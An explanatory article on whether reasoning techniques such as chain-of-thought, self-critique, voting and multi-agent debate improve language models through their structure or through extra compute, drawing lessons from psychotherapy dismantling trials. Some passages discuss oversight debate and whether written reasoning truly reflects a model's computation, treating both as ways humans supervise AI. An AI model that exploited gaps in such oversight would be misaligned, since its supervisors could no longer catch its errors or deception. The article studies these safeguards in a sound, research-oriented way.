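# Structure or extra compute: testing why chain-of-thought, self-critique and debate improve results

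## Why does a higher score not show that a technique's structure works?

Since 2022, researchers have proposed many techniques for getting better answers from a large language model without retraining it, such as having it write out its steps, criticise its own draft, or argue with copies of itself. The evidence for such a technique is usually that the model scores higher with it on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) than when it answers in one go. But nearly all of these techniques also make the model use more computation on each question, often several times more, and models tend to score higher with more computation however it is organised. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show whether the technique's structure or the extra computation caused the improvement.

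### How the techniques work

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time and runs the network again for each, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. A model call is one request, in which the model receives a prompt and returns text. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a less probable token. Ten sampled calls with the same prompt can therefore give ten different lines of reasoning and several different answers.

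In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this by including a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out. They used eight examples for most of their arithmetic tests. Many current models write such reasoning without examples.

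Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) added voting to chain-of-thought in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and called the method self-consistency. The model samples several responses to the same question, a script discards the reasoning, and the most common final answer is selected. They compared the vote over 40 sampled answers per question with a single greedy answer.

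Best-of-N selection also samples N answers, but a scorer then rates them and the system returns the highest-rated one. The scorer may be a reward model, a separate network trained to rate answers, as in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025), or the same model that generated the answers, prompted to pick one. Voting and best-of-N are both forms of repeated sampling because the model generates each answer independently of the others.

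Self-critique works on a single draft. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which the model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, then rewrites the answer given that feedback. The same model does all three steps, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

The word "debate" covers two arrangements with different aims. In one, multi-agent debate, several copies of a model cooperate on a joint answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had each copy, or agent, answer alone. They then gave each agent the others' answers and had it write an updated one, a step that could be repeated. They mostly used three agents and two rounds, and acknowledged that the process is "more costly".

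Oversight debate is an older method, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models each state an answer and take turns making short statements. The debate is zero-sum, and a human judge picks the winner by deciding which model gave the most true and useful information. Experimenters often compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed.

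### Three explanations for a gain

Each technique changes both the structure of the work (who writes what, and who reads it) and the compute (how much computation the system uses). In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted the model calls: one for a single chain of thought, seven for Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism, nine for best-of-N with eight samples, and nine for a debate in which three agents give opening answers and then revise twice. Chain-of-thought uses only one call, but it writes far more tokens than a bare answer. In oversight debate, the judge does part of the extra work by reading a longer argument. Comparing any of these techniques with one quick answer therefore tests both changes together.

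Extra compute is a plausible explanation for a higher score because it often helps. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), all four agent systems tested kept improving as their token budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million. But on the tasks in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), neither higher reasoning effort nor a majority vote over three runs measurably raised a current model's score. Experimenters therefore have to measure how much extra compute helps on a given task.

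Besides adding structure or compute, a technique can improve results by bringing in new information, such as the results of running a program's tests, a document that the baseline never saw, or the knowledge of a stronger model. In tests of self-critique on mathematics, Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain when the model judged its own work, but a gain of more than five points when an outside source could flag a wrong answer, even though the loop was the same. In oversight debate, the debaters often have a text that the judge cannot read, so every quotation from it gives the judge new information as well as supporting an argument.

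Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that if every agent receives the same prompt and no other outside information, the transcript of their discussion cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the prompt does. Any improvement must come from processing the prompt better. Debate can still help, since real models do not extract everything a prompt contains, but it is then one of several ways to spend computation on the same prompt and has to be compared with the others.

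These explanations can all be true at once, each accounting for part of the gain, and studies can test them separately. *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026) describes separate controls for the documents its agents retrieved and for their extra compute. In that study, extra compute alone did not reproduce the gain. How much of a gain comes from structure may also depend on the budget. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten beat independent agents by 10% when both sides had ten agents in total and by 27% when both had a hundred. Whether structure matters is therefore a question about a particular technique, task and budget.

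### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 60% of two-option questions correctly with a single call. An engineer sets up a debate in which three agents answer in a first round and revise in two more, and the debate is right 70% of the time. But the debate used nine calls, so the gain could have come from the extra calls rather than the debate's structure. To find out, the engineer would need to know how the model does with nine calls and no debate.

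Take n separate answers, each correct with probability p and independent of the rest, with n odd to avoid ties. The chance that one particular set of k answers is right and all the others are wrong is p multiplied by itself k times, times (1 − p) multiplied by itself n − k times. There are "n choose k" such sets. The majority is right whenever k exceeds half of n, so one adds up all those cases:

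$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For three answers at p = 0.6, the probability that exactly two are correct is 3 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.432, and the probability that all three are correct is 0.216. The probability that a majority is correct is therefore 64.8%. It rises to 68.3% with five answers and 73.3% with nine.

So the debate beats one call by 10 points but loses to a nine-call vote by 3.3. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses the gain over a single call as the gain from the best non-communicating use of the same budget, plus whatever the communicating system adds or loses relative to that. If the vote stands in for the best alternative, the 10-point gain is +13.3 from compute and −3.3 from the debate. He adds that this is an accounting identity and does not by itself identify causes. A vote over the three opening answers would already score 64.8%, so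 nearly half of the apparent benefit of debating exists before any agent has read another's answer. Comparing the debate with only nine independent calls also favors the debate, because its later rounds use extra compute to read the earlier answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 published comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer. In 53 of them, the system lost its lead when compared with repeated sampling, although most of those leads were within the noise to begin with.

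### What the independence assumption hides

The formula goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes more reliable as their number grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who never influence each other may still not be independent, because shared evidence and habits of thought can lead them to the same errors. Answers sampled from one model can also err together, because they share the question, the training data and the model.

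A model that scores 60% on a benchmark rarely has a 60% chance of being right on every question. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, give each question its own success rate. Adding votes moves the majority's chance of being right towards 100% if that rate is above one half, and towards zero if it is below. At a success rate of 0.4, a majority of nine votes is right only 26.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single call, because voting tends to select the model's most common answer, which is wrong on such a question.

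A single call could score 60% on two different benchmarks. On one, every question has a 60% success rate. On the other, two thirds of the questions have an 80% success rate and the remaining third have a 20% success rate.

| Votes | Every question at 60% | Two thirds at 80%, one third at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 66.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% |

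On the mixed benchmark, the conclusion about the debate reverses. Its 70% now beats a majority vote over nine answers, and would beat a vote over any number, because voting can't correct the third of the questions that the model usually gets wrong. A debate that corrected some of them would have shown a real benefit over voting. We can't tell the two kinds of benchmark apart from the single-call score, so the formula can't replace drawing nine answers to each actual question and counting the votes.

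*Odds Law* (2026) quantifies the loss. If any two votes have correlation γ, then n votes concentrate only as sharply as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes. In the mixed benchmark, γ is one third, so nine votes are equivalent to about two and a half independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than three. Adding votes can even lower a score. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls. They attributed the fall to hard questions, on which accuracy kept dropping after the easy questions had little room left to improve.

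Polling different models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored below the best single model. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, where the correct answer only needs to be the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, but whose most common answer is still correct because its errors are spread over many different answers.

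### Why the cause matters

The most obvious reason to separate the effect of structure from that of extra compute is money. If picking the most common of nine independent answers works as well as a nine-call debate, it is simpler to build, and all nine calls can run at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a 2025 post about its research tool, reports that the multi-agent system outscored a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reports that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic's engineers concluded that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". But the 80% figure is a correlation. Any way of using the tokens might work as well, or a single agent might have no good way to use them, in which case a structure that puts a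 large budget to use is worth paying for. Only a comparison at equal budgets can distinguish between these explanations.

The reason a technique improves answers also affects what people can infer from a model's written reasoning. Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, while leaving open how fully it reflects the underlying computation. If a row of meaningless dots of the same length improved answers just as much, the written steps would be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Anyone reading them to catch mistakes or bad intentions would be relying on text that the answer might not depend on. Wei and colleagues tested a version of the dots and found no such gain in their models.

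When debate is used for oversight, the argument for its safety rests on its structure. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case on this basis, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Research on the protocol continues in projects such as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

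The argument that debate protects a judge from lies assumes that the protection comes from the debaters opposing each other. If judges do better with a debate only because the debaters quote passages the judges had not seen, or because the judges have twice as much to read, a single adviser could supply both. The improvement in accuracy would be real, and a company might reasonably pay for it, but it would give no reason to expect a debater to expose a lie that the judge could not have caught alone.

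## How do clinical trials isolate the active part of a treatment?

Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. A course of therapy includes specific techniques, such as teaching patients to question their gloomy thoughts, but also hours of attention from a sympathetic person, an explanation of what is wrong, and a reason to expect improvement. If patients get better, any of these could be the cause. Researchers call the techniques specific factors and the rest, which almost every therapy shares, common factors. Gaab (2018) traces the dispute over which ones matter to Saul Rosenzweig, who wondered in 1936 whether the factors "alleged to be operating" in a therapy were the ones that actually operated. For language models, a technique's structure corresponds to the specific factors, and compute to the common ones.

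### Finding a fair control

The simplest trial compares treated patients with people on a waiting list. This accounts for recovery that would have happened anyway, but the two groups still differ in everything the treatment provides, so a better outcome doesn't show which part helped. The comparison can also exaggerate the benefit. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, note that people on a waiting list may put off helping themselves, and that their symptoms often get worse.

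An attention control is a stronger comparison. Patients in the control group spend time with a therapist who listens and encourages them but does not use the techniques being tested. Researchers can also match the dose by giving both groups the same number of sessions of the same length. In 2003, Baskin and colleagues examined how closely such controls resembled the treatments. They called a control structurally equivalent if it matched the treatment in the number, length and format of sessions, the therapists' training, how much therapists tailored it to the patient, and how freely patients could discuss relevant topics. Therapies had a larger advantage over controls that fell short of this standard. Their advantage over structurally equivalent controls was negligible, according to Watkins and Newbold (2020) in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*. The two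 sets of trials may have differed in other ways, so weak controls may not explain the whole gap. But a therapy's apparent benefit depends a good deal on what researchers compare it with.

A true placebo for talk therapy may be impossible. A sugar pill can look and taste like a drug while lacking its active chemical, so neither doctor nor patient needs to know who is taking which. But a therapist always knows which therapy they are giving, as Locher and colleagues point out, and patients judge how convincing it is. If the control seems less convincing, patients in the other group may do better only because they expected to. Yet a control with an equally convincing account of the patient's problems starts to become a therapy itself, as Watkins and Newbold observe. This is a serious objection to placebo trials of whole therapies, but it has less force when both groups receive a credible therapy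 and only one component differs.

### Taking a therapy apart

Researchers can compare a full treatment with a version that lacks one component (a dismantling design), or an existing treatment with a version that adds one (an additive design). Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, argue that such studies come closest to a gold standard for showing that a specific technique works, because both groups get the attention, the encouragement and all the other techniques. If patients do better with the component than without it, the component must have contributed.

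The best-known example concerns cognitive therapy for depression. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues theorised that depressed people hold deep negative beliefs, known as core schemas, and that therapy works by changing them. The therapy has three main components. In behavioural activation, patients start doing rewarding things again. In work on automatic thoughts, they learn to notice and answer the negative thoughts that come up in daily life. In the third component, the therapist helps them identify and change their core schemas.

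*A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues, 1996) randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments: behavioural activation alone, behavioural activation plus work on automatic thoughts, or full cognitive-behavioural therapy. Patients in all three groups did about equally well, both at the end of treatment and later. Over a two-year follow-up, behavioural activation alone prevented relapse as well as the full therapy did.

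Jacobson later wrote that these results challenged the idea that therapists must confront core schemas directly, and they led to a new version of behavioural activation as a stand-alone treatment. Ahn and Wampold instead cited the trial as evidence that the specific components of cognitive therapy were not responsible for its benefits. The trial can't be used to choose between these readings, because every patient received behavioural activation. As Watkins and Newbold explain, it tested only what the cognitive work adds to behavioural activation. It could not show what behavioural activation achieves, or how well the cognitive work would do without it. In three small trials that removed behavioural activation from the full therapy, patients did worse on average, but the estimate was very imprecise and the trials had a considerable risk of bias.

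The result is also less precise than "no difference" suggests. Researchers usually express the difference between two groups as an effect size, d, which is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. In this section, a positive d favours the fuller treatment. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) reports a d of −0.06 for Jacobson's trial at the end of treatment, with a standard error of 0.20, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.33. That interval includes 0.24, which Watkins and Newbold cite as the smallest difference that matters clinically in depression. The trial therefore makes a large benefit from the cognitive components unlikely, but doesn't rule out a clinically meaningful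 one.

### What the pooled trials found

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, can detect smaller effects. Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 comparisons from component studies published in four journals in the 1990s. On average, patients who received fewer components did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. Bell and colleagues later gathered 66 studies with 3,244 participants and analysed the two designs separately. The table gives results for the problem each therapy targeted, except for Ahn and Wampold's results, which combine all outcomes.

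| Meta-analysis | d at end of treatment (95% interval) | d at follow-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Wampold, both designs | −0.20 (−0.54 to 0.15) | not examined |
| Bell and colleagues, component removed | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| Bell and colleagues, component added | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |

So removing a component seemed to make no difference, while adding one helped a little. Bell and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect which components researchers choose to test. They usually add a component because they believe in it, and often remove one because they suspect it is unnecessary. Their hopes may also have influenced how they ran the trials.

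The small gain could also come from dose, since an added component can mean more therapy. Bell and colleagues compared eight additive studies that gave extra sessions with 26 that kept contact time equal. The effect at the end of treatment was almost identical, 0.143 with extra sessions and 0.145 without. This comparison, the clinical counterpart of matching compute, suggests that extra time did not cause the gain, although eight studies are not many. The larger gain at follow-up is less certain, because Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold could not reproduce it when they re-analysed the data in 2015 using methods designed for repeated measurements.

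Most of the individual trials were far too small to detect the effect of a single component. Bell and colleagues found an average of 23 patients per group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least 0.84. The average difference between a whole active treatment and a placebo is 0.48, and the effect of one component should be smaller. Among 16 component trials for adult depression published by early 2016, only one had enough patients to detect a small effect reliably, and none of the others could reliably detect a d below 0.55. That one trial found a benefit from adding training in emotion regulation to cognitive behavioural therapy. When a small trial finds no significant difference, researchers can't conclude that the two treatments are equivalent.

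Pooling reduces this problem, but an average near zero could hide a few useful components among many useless ones. Ahn and Wampold replied that the results varied no more from study to study than chance would produce, so there was no sign of separate groups of useful and useless components. They acknowledged that their test can miss real variation when trials are small.

Eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR) shows how hard it is to establish whether even a single component helps. In this therapy, best known as a treatment for trauma, patients recall a distressing memory while moving their eyes from side to side. Critics suspect that the eye movements add nothing to facing the memory. Bell and colleagues included ten trials that compared EMDR with a version without the eye movements. In some of them, patients kept their eyes fixed or tapped their fingers as a sham component.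 The average effect of the eye movements was −0.02. Combining the standard errors of the ten trials gives an interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.21, which excludes a large benefit but not a small one.

Bell and colleagues note that many of these trials seem to have been designed to debunk the eye movements. The choice of sham also affects what a trial can show. If any distracting task helps people face a memory, finger tapping will work as well as eye movements, and a tie would show only that eye movements are not special.

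### Components that work together

Even a large dismantling trial can mislead when components affect one another. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, although removing both would make the treatment less effective. If two components only work in combination, removing one also disables the other, so the removed component looks more effective than it would be alone. Order can matter too. Bell and colleagues point out that patients tend to improve most in the early weeks, so whatever the therapist does first may look like the most effective part. Few trials have tested for such effects. In *A component and process analysis of cognitive therapy*, Zettle and Hayes (1987) gave three components in different sequences and concluded that their benefits simply added up, but they had only 12 patients.

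Factorial designs test combinations of components. Watkins and Newbold show how Jacobson's trial would look in this form. Each of the three components is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the therapy, including one with none of the three. Jacobson's trial had only three of these versions, whereas a factorial trial would randomly assign patients to all eight. To estimate the effect of behavioural activation, researchers would compare the four versions that include it with the four that don't. They could also check whether its effect is larger in patients who receive work on automatic thoughts than in those who don't.

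Every patient in a factorial trial helps to estimate the effect of every component, so the design makes good use of a limited sample. But the number of versions doubles with each added component. In their IMPROVE-2 trial, Watkins and Newbold studied seven components of an internet-based therapy in 767 adults with depression. A full design would have needed 128 versions. They used 32, chosen so that each component was present in half of them. This smaller design cannot separate interactions among three or more components from simpler effects, so they had to assume those interactions were negligible.

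Researchers can also look for the effects of individual components in existing trials. *Emergent approaches to the meta-analysis of multiple heterogeneous complex interventions* (Melendez-Torres, Bonell and Thomas, 2015) describes labelling each treatment by its components and estimating each component's effect, as if the trials formed one large factorial experiment. This is cheaper than running a new trial, but the results are less certain because the labels may miss an important ingredient and there may be too little data to estimate how components interact.

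Two less common designs change little except the active ingredient or the patient's beliefs about it. Kim, Wollburg and Roth (2012) trained some patients with panic disorder to raise the carbon dioxide level in their breath and others to lower it. Locher and colleagues report that neither group did better than the other, which the experimenters attributed to common factors. But both groups practised controlling their breathing, which could itself be an active ingredient. In an open/hidden design, people receive the same treatment with different explanations. Tondorf and colleagues (2017) gave healthy volunteers an online writing exercise and told only some of them that it would improve their mood in the long run. Negative feelings declined over the long term only in the group that had been told.

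### What equal outcomes prove

Rosenzweig illustrated his argument for common factors with the Dodo in *Alice in Wonderland*, who declares after a race that everybody has won. Wampold and colleagues (1997) pooled direct comparisons between bona fide therapies, meaning credible treatments delivered by trained therapists, and found them roughly equally effective. Ahn and Wampold add that the quality of the relationship between patient and therapist early in treatment predicts the outcome, and that results differ more between therapists than between treatments. They argue that this evidence, together with the component studies, suggests that therapy works mainly through the relationship, a healing setting and the patient's belief in the treatment.

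This case is stronger than the component studies alone, but it still infers a shared cause from equal outcomes, which DeRubeis (2005) identifies as a recurring argument in the field. The inference is doubtful because two therapies can work equally well for different reasons. Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott (1986), in *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?*, list other possibilities, including that the outcome measures are too crude to reveal the differences. Bell and colleagues argue by analogy that if chemotherapy plus radiation worked no better than either alone against some cancer, nobody would conclude that the patients had recovered because of their doctors' attention. The evidence about therapeutic relationships is also mostly correlational, and patients who are already improving may get on better with their therapists. Watkins and Newbold cite a review that found the evidence too weak to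 establish either specific or common factors as the cause.

Likewise, if debate and voting improve a language model's results equally with the same amount of compute, that doesn't show that compute alone caused the improvement, since each method may use it in its own way.

### From patients to language models

Some clinical researchers are applying these designs to software. Morimoto, Lindbergh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Ingredients in Digital Cognitive Interventions*, discuss computer programs that train attention and self-control in psychiatric patients. Trials often compare these programs with ordinary games that take the same amount of time. But the games usually differ in several other ways, such as how they adjust difficulty and reward the player. Morimoto and colleagues therefore recommend comparing versions of a program that are identical except for one feature, such as its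 rewards.

Each clinical design has a rough counterpart in experiments on language models.

| Clinical design | Counterpart for language models | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | One quick answer | Whether the whole technique helps |
| Dose matching | Equal tokens, calls or cost for both methods | Whether the gain remains at equal compute |
| Attention control | The same number of tokens without relevant content | Whether extra tokens help by themselves |
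| Two bona fide therapies | Debate against a vote at equal cost | Which method uses the budget better |
| Dismantling | A debate in which agents revise without seeing one another's answers | Whether the exchange of answers matters |
| Additive | Voting with and without a self-critique step, at equal total cost | Whether the critique earns its share of the budget |
| Sham component | A critique of equal length about a different question | Whether the content of the critique matters |
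| Factorial | Every combination of one or several samples, with and without critique | Whether each part helps, and whether they help more together |
| Opposite ingredients | Agents told to look for agreement or for disagreement | Whether the specific instruction matters |
| Open/hidden | The same steps with a different stated purpose | Whether the wording of the prompt affects the result |

A vote over independent answers is a useful control but not a placebo, because voting often improves accuracy by itself. If debate loses to a vote, the exchange between agents may still have helped, just less than using the same compute to generate more answers. To find out whether the exchange had any effect, an experimenter needs to compare debate with a dismantled version that leaves the exchange out.

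Models are much easier to test repeatedly than patients. A patient can't go through the same depression twice, so a clinical trial has to compare different people, who vary widely in how they respond. An experimenter can give the same question to a fresh copy of a model under every condition, as many times as the budget allows. Differences in question difficulty then affect all conditions equally, and running more conditions costs far less than recruiting more patients. Low statistical power is therefore easier to avoid, though it still occurs when a benchmark has few questions or the experimenter runs each condition only once.

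Unlike patients, models don't expect to recover, and they don't get better or worse while they wait. But the wording of a prompt can act as a cue. An instruction to find the mistake in an answer implies that there is one, so a model may change its answer even if its critique found nothing wrong. Calling a model an expert on a panel may change how carefully it works before any discussion begins. Experimenters therefore have to keep such wording the same in both conditions or vary it separately.

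Experimenters also have expectations. Someone who has spent weeks refining the prompts for a new debate method may write the baseline prompt in five minutes, much as researchers who favour one therapy may train its therapists better. Locher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the advantage of therapies over supposed placebos disappeared once the analysts accounted for such preferences. Oversight debates with human judges have all the difficulties of clinical trials, because the judges get tired, learn from earlier questions and form opinions about which procedure should help them.

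## What must be held equal, and which comparison groups are needed?

Techniques can't simply be matched on computation, because computation has no single unit. Researchers have measured it in tokens, arithmetic operations, model calls, money and waiting time. Two techniques that use the same amount by one measure can differ severalfold by another, so the choice of measure can determine which one performs better in a comparison.

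### The cost of one debate

Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and each answer takes 300. Three agents answer it and then revise twice, rereading the question and all the earlier answers before each revision. They write nine answers, or 2,700 tokens. Each agent reads 200 tokens in the first round, 1,100 in the second and 2,000 in the third, so together they read 9,900.

The model reads 200 tokens and writes 300 for each independent answer. Nine such answers match the debate in calls and in tokens written. But the debate uses 12,600 tokens in total, counting both reading and writing, so matching that total allows a vote among about 25 independent answers at 500 tokens each. In the earlier example, where each independent answer had a 60% chance of being right, a vote among nine answers scored 73.3%. A vote among 25 scores 84.6%.

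Money gives a figure in between, because providers usually charge less for a token that the model reads than for one it writes. Wang and colleagues express the price of a request as

$$c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$$

where $n_I$ and $n_O$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the prices per token. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices the debate costs 9.4 cents and an independent answer 0.68 cents, which pays for 13 votes.

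| What is held equal | Used by the debate | Votes for the same amount | Score of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 | 73.3% |
| Tokens written | 2,700 | 9 | 73.3% |
| Money | 9.4 cents | 13 | 77.1% |
| Tokens read and written | 12,600 | 25 | 84.6% |

A debate that scored 80% would beat the vote in the first three rows and lose to it in the last. The choice matters less where extra votes add little. On the earlier benchmark that mixed easy and hard questions, going from 9 to 25 votes raises the score only from 66.0% to 66.7%.

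Discounts change the money row. Wang and colleagues note that when one request asks for several answers to the same question, the provider may charge for reading the question only once. The debate's price then buys 15 votes. If the provider also charged only once for each passage of the debate's transcript, the debate would cost less, and its price would buy about ten votes.

A change in price alone can also change which method is the better choice. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a vote over three answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 50 of 60 mathematics problems at 14.4 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer per problem, at 10.3 cents each, so it was both more accurate and cheaper. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the peak price, the vote cost 7.2 cents per problem, which made it a reasonable choice on a tight budget.

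In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that the right measure depends on who will use it. A company choosing a product cares about money, including current discounts. A researcher comparing methods needs a measure that won't change next year, which favours compute. Wang and colleagues recommend total tokens for most purposes. That is a sensible default for testing structure, because rereading a debate's transcript uses computation that could have produced more votes. But it favours voting, because it counts reading and writing equally even though reading is faster and cheaper. By every measure in the table, a debate wins if it beats 25 votes and loses if it does worse than nine. Between those points, the conclusion holds only for the measure chosen.

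### Arithmetic, memory and waiting time

A count of arithmetic operations depends on which of two versions of the standard formula is used. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token, or 16 billion for a model with eight billion parameters. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) applies this only to the tokens a model writes. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) also applies it to the tokens the model reads. The debate above uses as many operations as nine votes under one version and 25 under the other.

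Both versions leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention work per token grows with the length of the text, so the total for an answer grows roughly with the square of its length. A single chain of 2,700 tokens therefore needs about nine times as much attention work as nine separate answers of 300 tokens (2,700² versus 9 × 300²), even though the token counts are equal.

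The chip also has to fetch stored data about the earlier tokens every time it writes a new one, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, give the example of Qwen3-0.6B, which occupies 1.2 gigabytes but needs 3.5 gigabytes to store 32,000 tokens of context. When they counted only arithmetic, sampling small models many times was the most efficient way to reach high accuracy on competition mathematics, but a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient once they included memory access. They calculated efficiency from a chip's specifications rather than from timed runs.

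Ranking methods by waiting time gives yet another order. All the answers in a vote can run in parallel, so with enough chips 25 votes take about as long as one answer, while a three-round debate takes at least three times as long. On a single chip this advantage shrinks. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports that one model took 3,424 seconds to check 32 candidate solutions with written reasoning, more than twice as long as generating them. Waiting time also depends on how busy the provider is, so it is hard to reproduce.

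### The judge's tokens and the engineer's time

Many techniques use a model to choose among answers, and leaving out the cost of that choice can reverse a result. Singhi and colleagues studied a verifier, a model that writes out a check of each solution before judging it. They generated S solutions and V checks of each. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

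$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Their main verifier used 32 checks, each up to twice as long as a solution, so each solution counted as 65 units of compute instead of one. The verifier matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions, but with the checks included it needed eight times as much compute. It needed 128 times as much to improve on voting's best score by 3.8%. They took λ from the length limits rather than from the tokens actually written, so these multiples are approximate, but the checks still use too much compute to leave out of the comparison.

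Studies still often ignore the computation used to choose among answers. Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier controlled studies of extra computation at answering time. Seven used a model or scorer to choose among answers, and only two of those counted the computation this took.

Tuning adds to a system's cost. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of developing a system from the variable cost of each run. They searched for prompts that kept accuracy while using fewer tokens on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. With GPT-3.5, this cut the cost per question by 53% compared with a standard prompt optimiser. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

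Prompt tuning matters in a test of structure, even when it takes almost no resources, because a better prompt can raise a score without changing the structure or compute. The methods being compared should therefore get the same number of tuning attempts, on questions that do not appear in the final test.

### Budgets that models do not spend

Experimenters often give systems the same compute limit without matching how much they actually use. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set equal limits on thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. With a limit of 500 on the FRAMES benchmark, Qwen3-30B used 474 thinking tokens on its own and 500 in a debate. With a limit of 10,000, it used 1,307 on its own and 4,061 in a debate. A single model generally did at least as well as the multi-agent systems in this study, and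 using fewer tokens cannot explain that. But if the debate had won at the higher limit, extra compute could have been the reason.

The problem is worse with models that run on a company's servers. Google Cloud describes the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 as a "soft upper limit". When Tran and Kiela requested 1,000 thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's interface reported that the model had used 637 and returned about 354 tokens of reasoning text. When they requested 10,000, it reported 1,687 on average and returned 251 words, or about 359 tokens. So a tenfold increase in the requested budget raised the reported count by a factor of 2.6 and hardly changed the visible text.

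Tran and Kiela suggest that the reported count includes reasoning that the interface doesn't return, but they could not check this. Splitting the work among several calls also produced more visible reasoning. With a requested budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 390 tokens of reasoning on its own and 693 when agents worked through the question in sequence. Because neither the reported count nor the visible count was reliable, Tran and Kiela matched the requested budgets. Their Gemini results are therefore less well controlled than their results for the open models, whose reasoning they could cut off at the limit.

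Asking for brevity in the prompt does not ensure that methods use equal compute. In an example from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model told to use 50 tokens wrote 86, and with an unreasonably small budget it wrote 157. Giving methods the same spending cap does not ensure equal spending either. Yang and colleagues capped two techniques at four times the allowance for a single answer. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on mathematics problems, generating three answers and picking one cost 17.6 cents, while criticising and revising a single answer cost 9.6 cents.

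Experimenters should measure how much compute each system used and add samples to the system that used less until the averages match. They should not just compare questions on which the two systems happened to use similar amounts, because models tend to write more on questions they find hard, so this would partly select questions by difficulty. In Tran and Kiela's data, Qwen3-30B on its own used an average of 666 thinking tokens on questions that both it and the sequential agents got right, and 787 on those that both got wrong.

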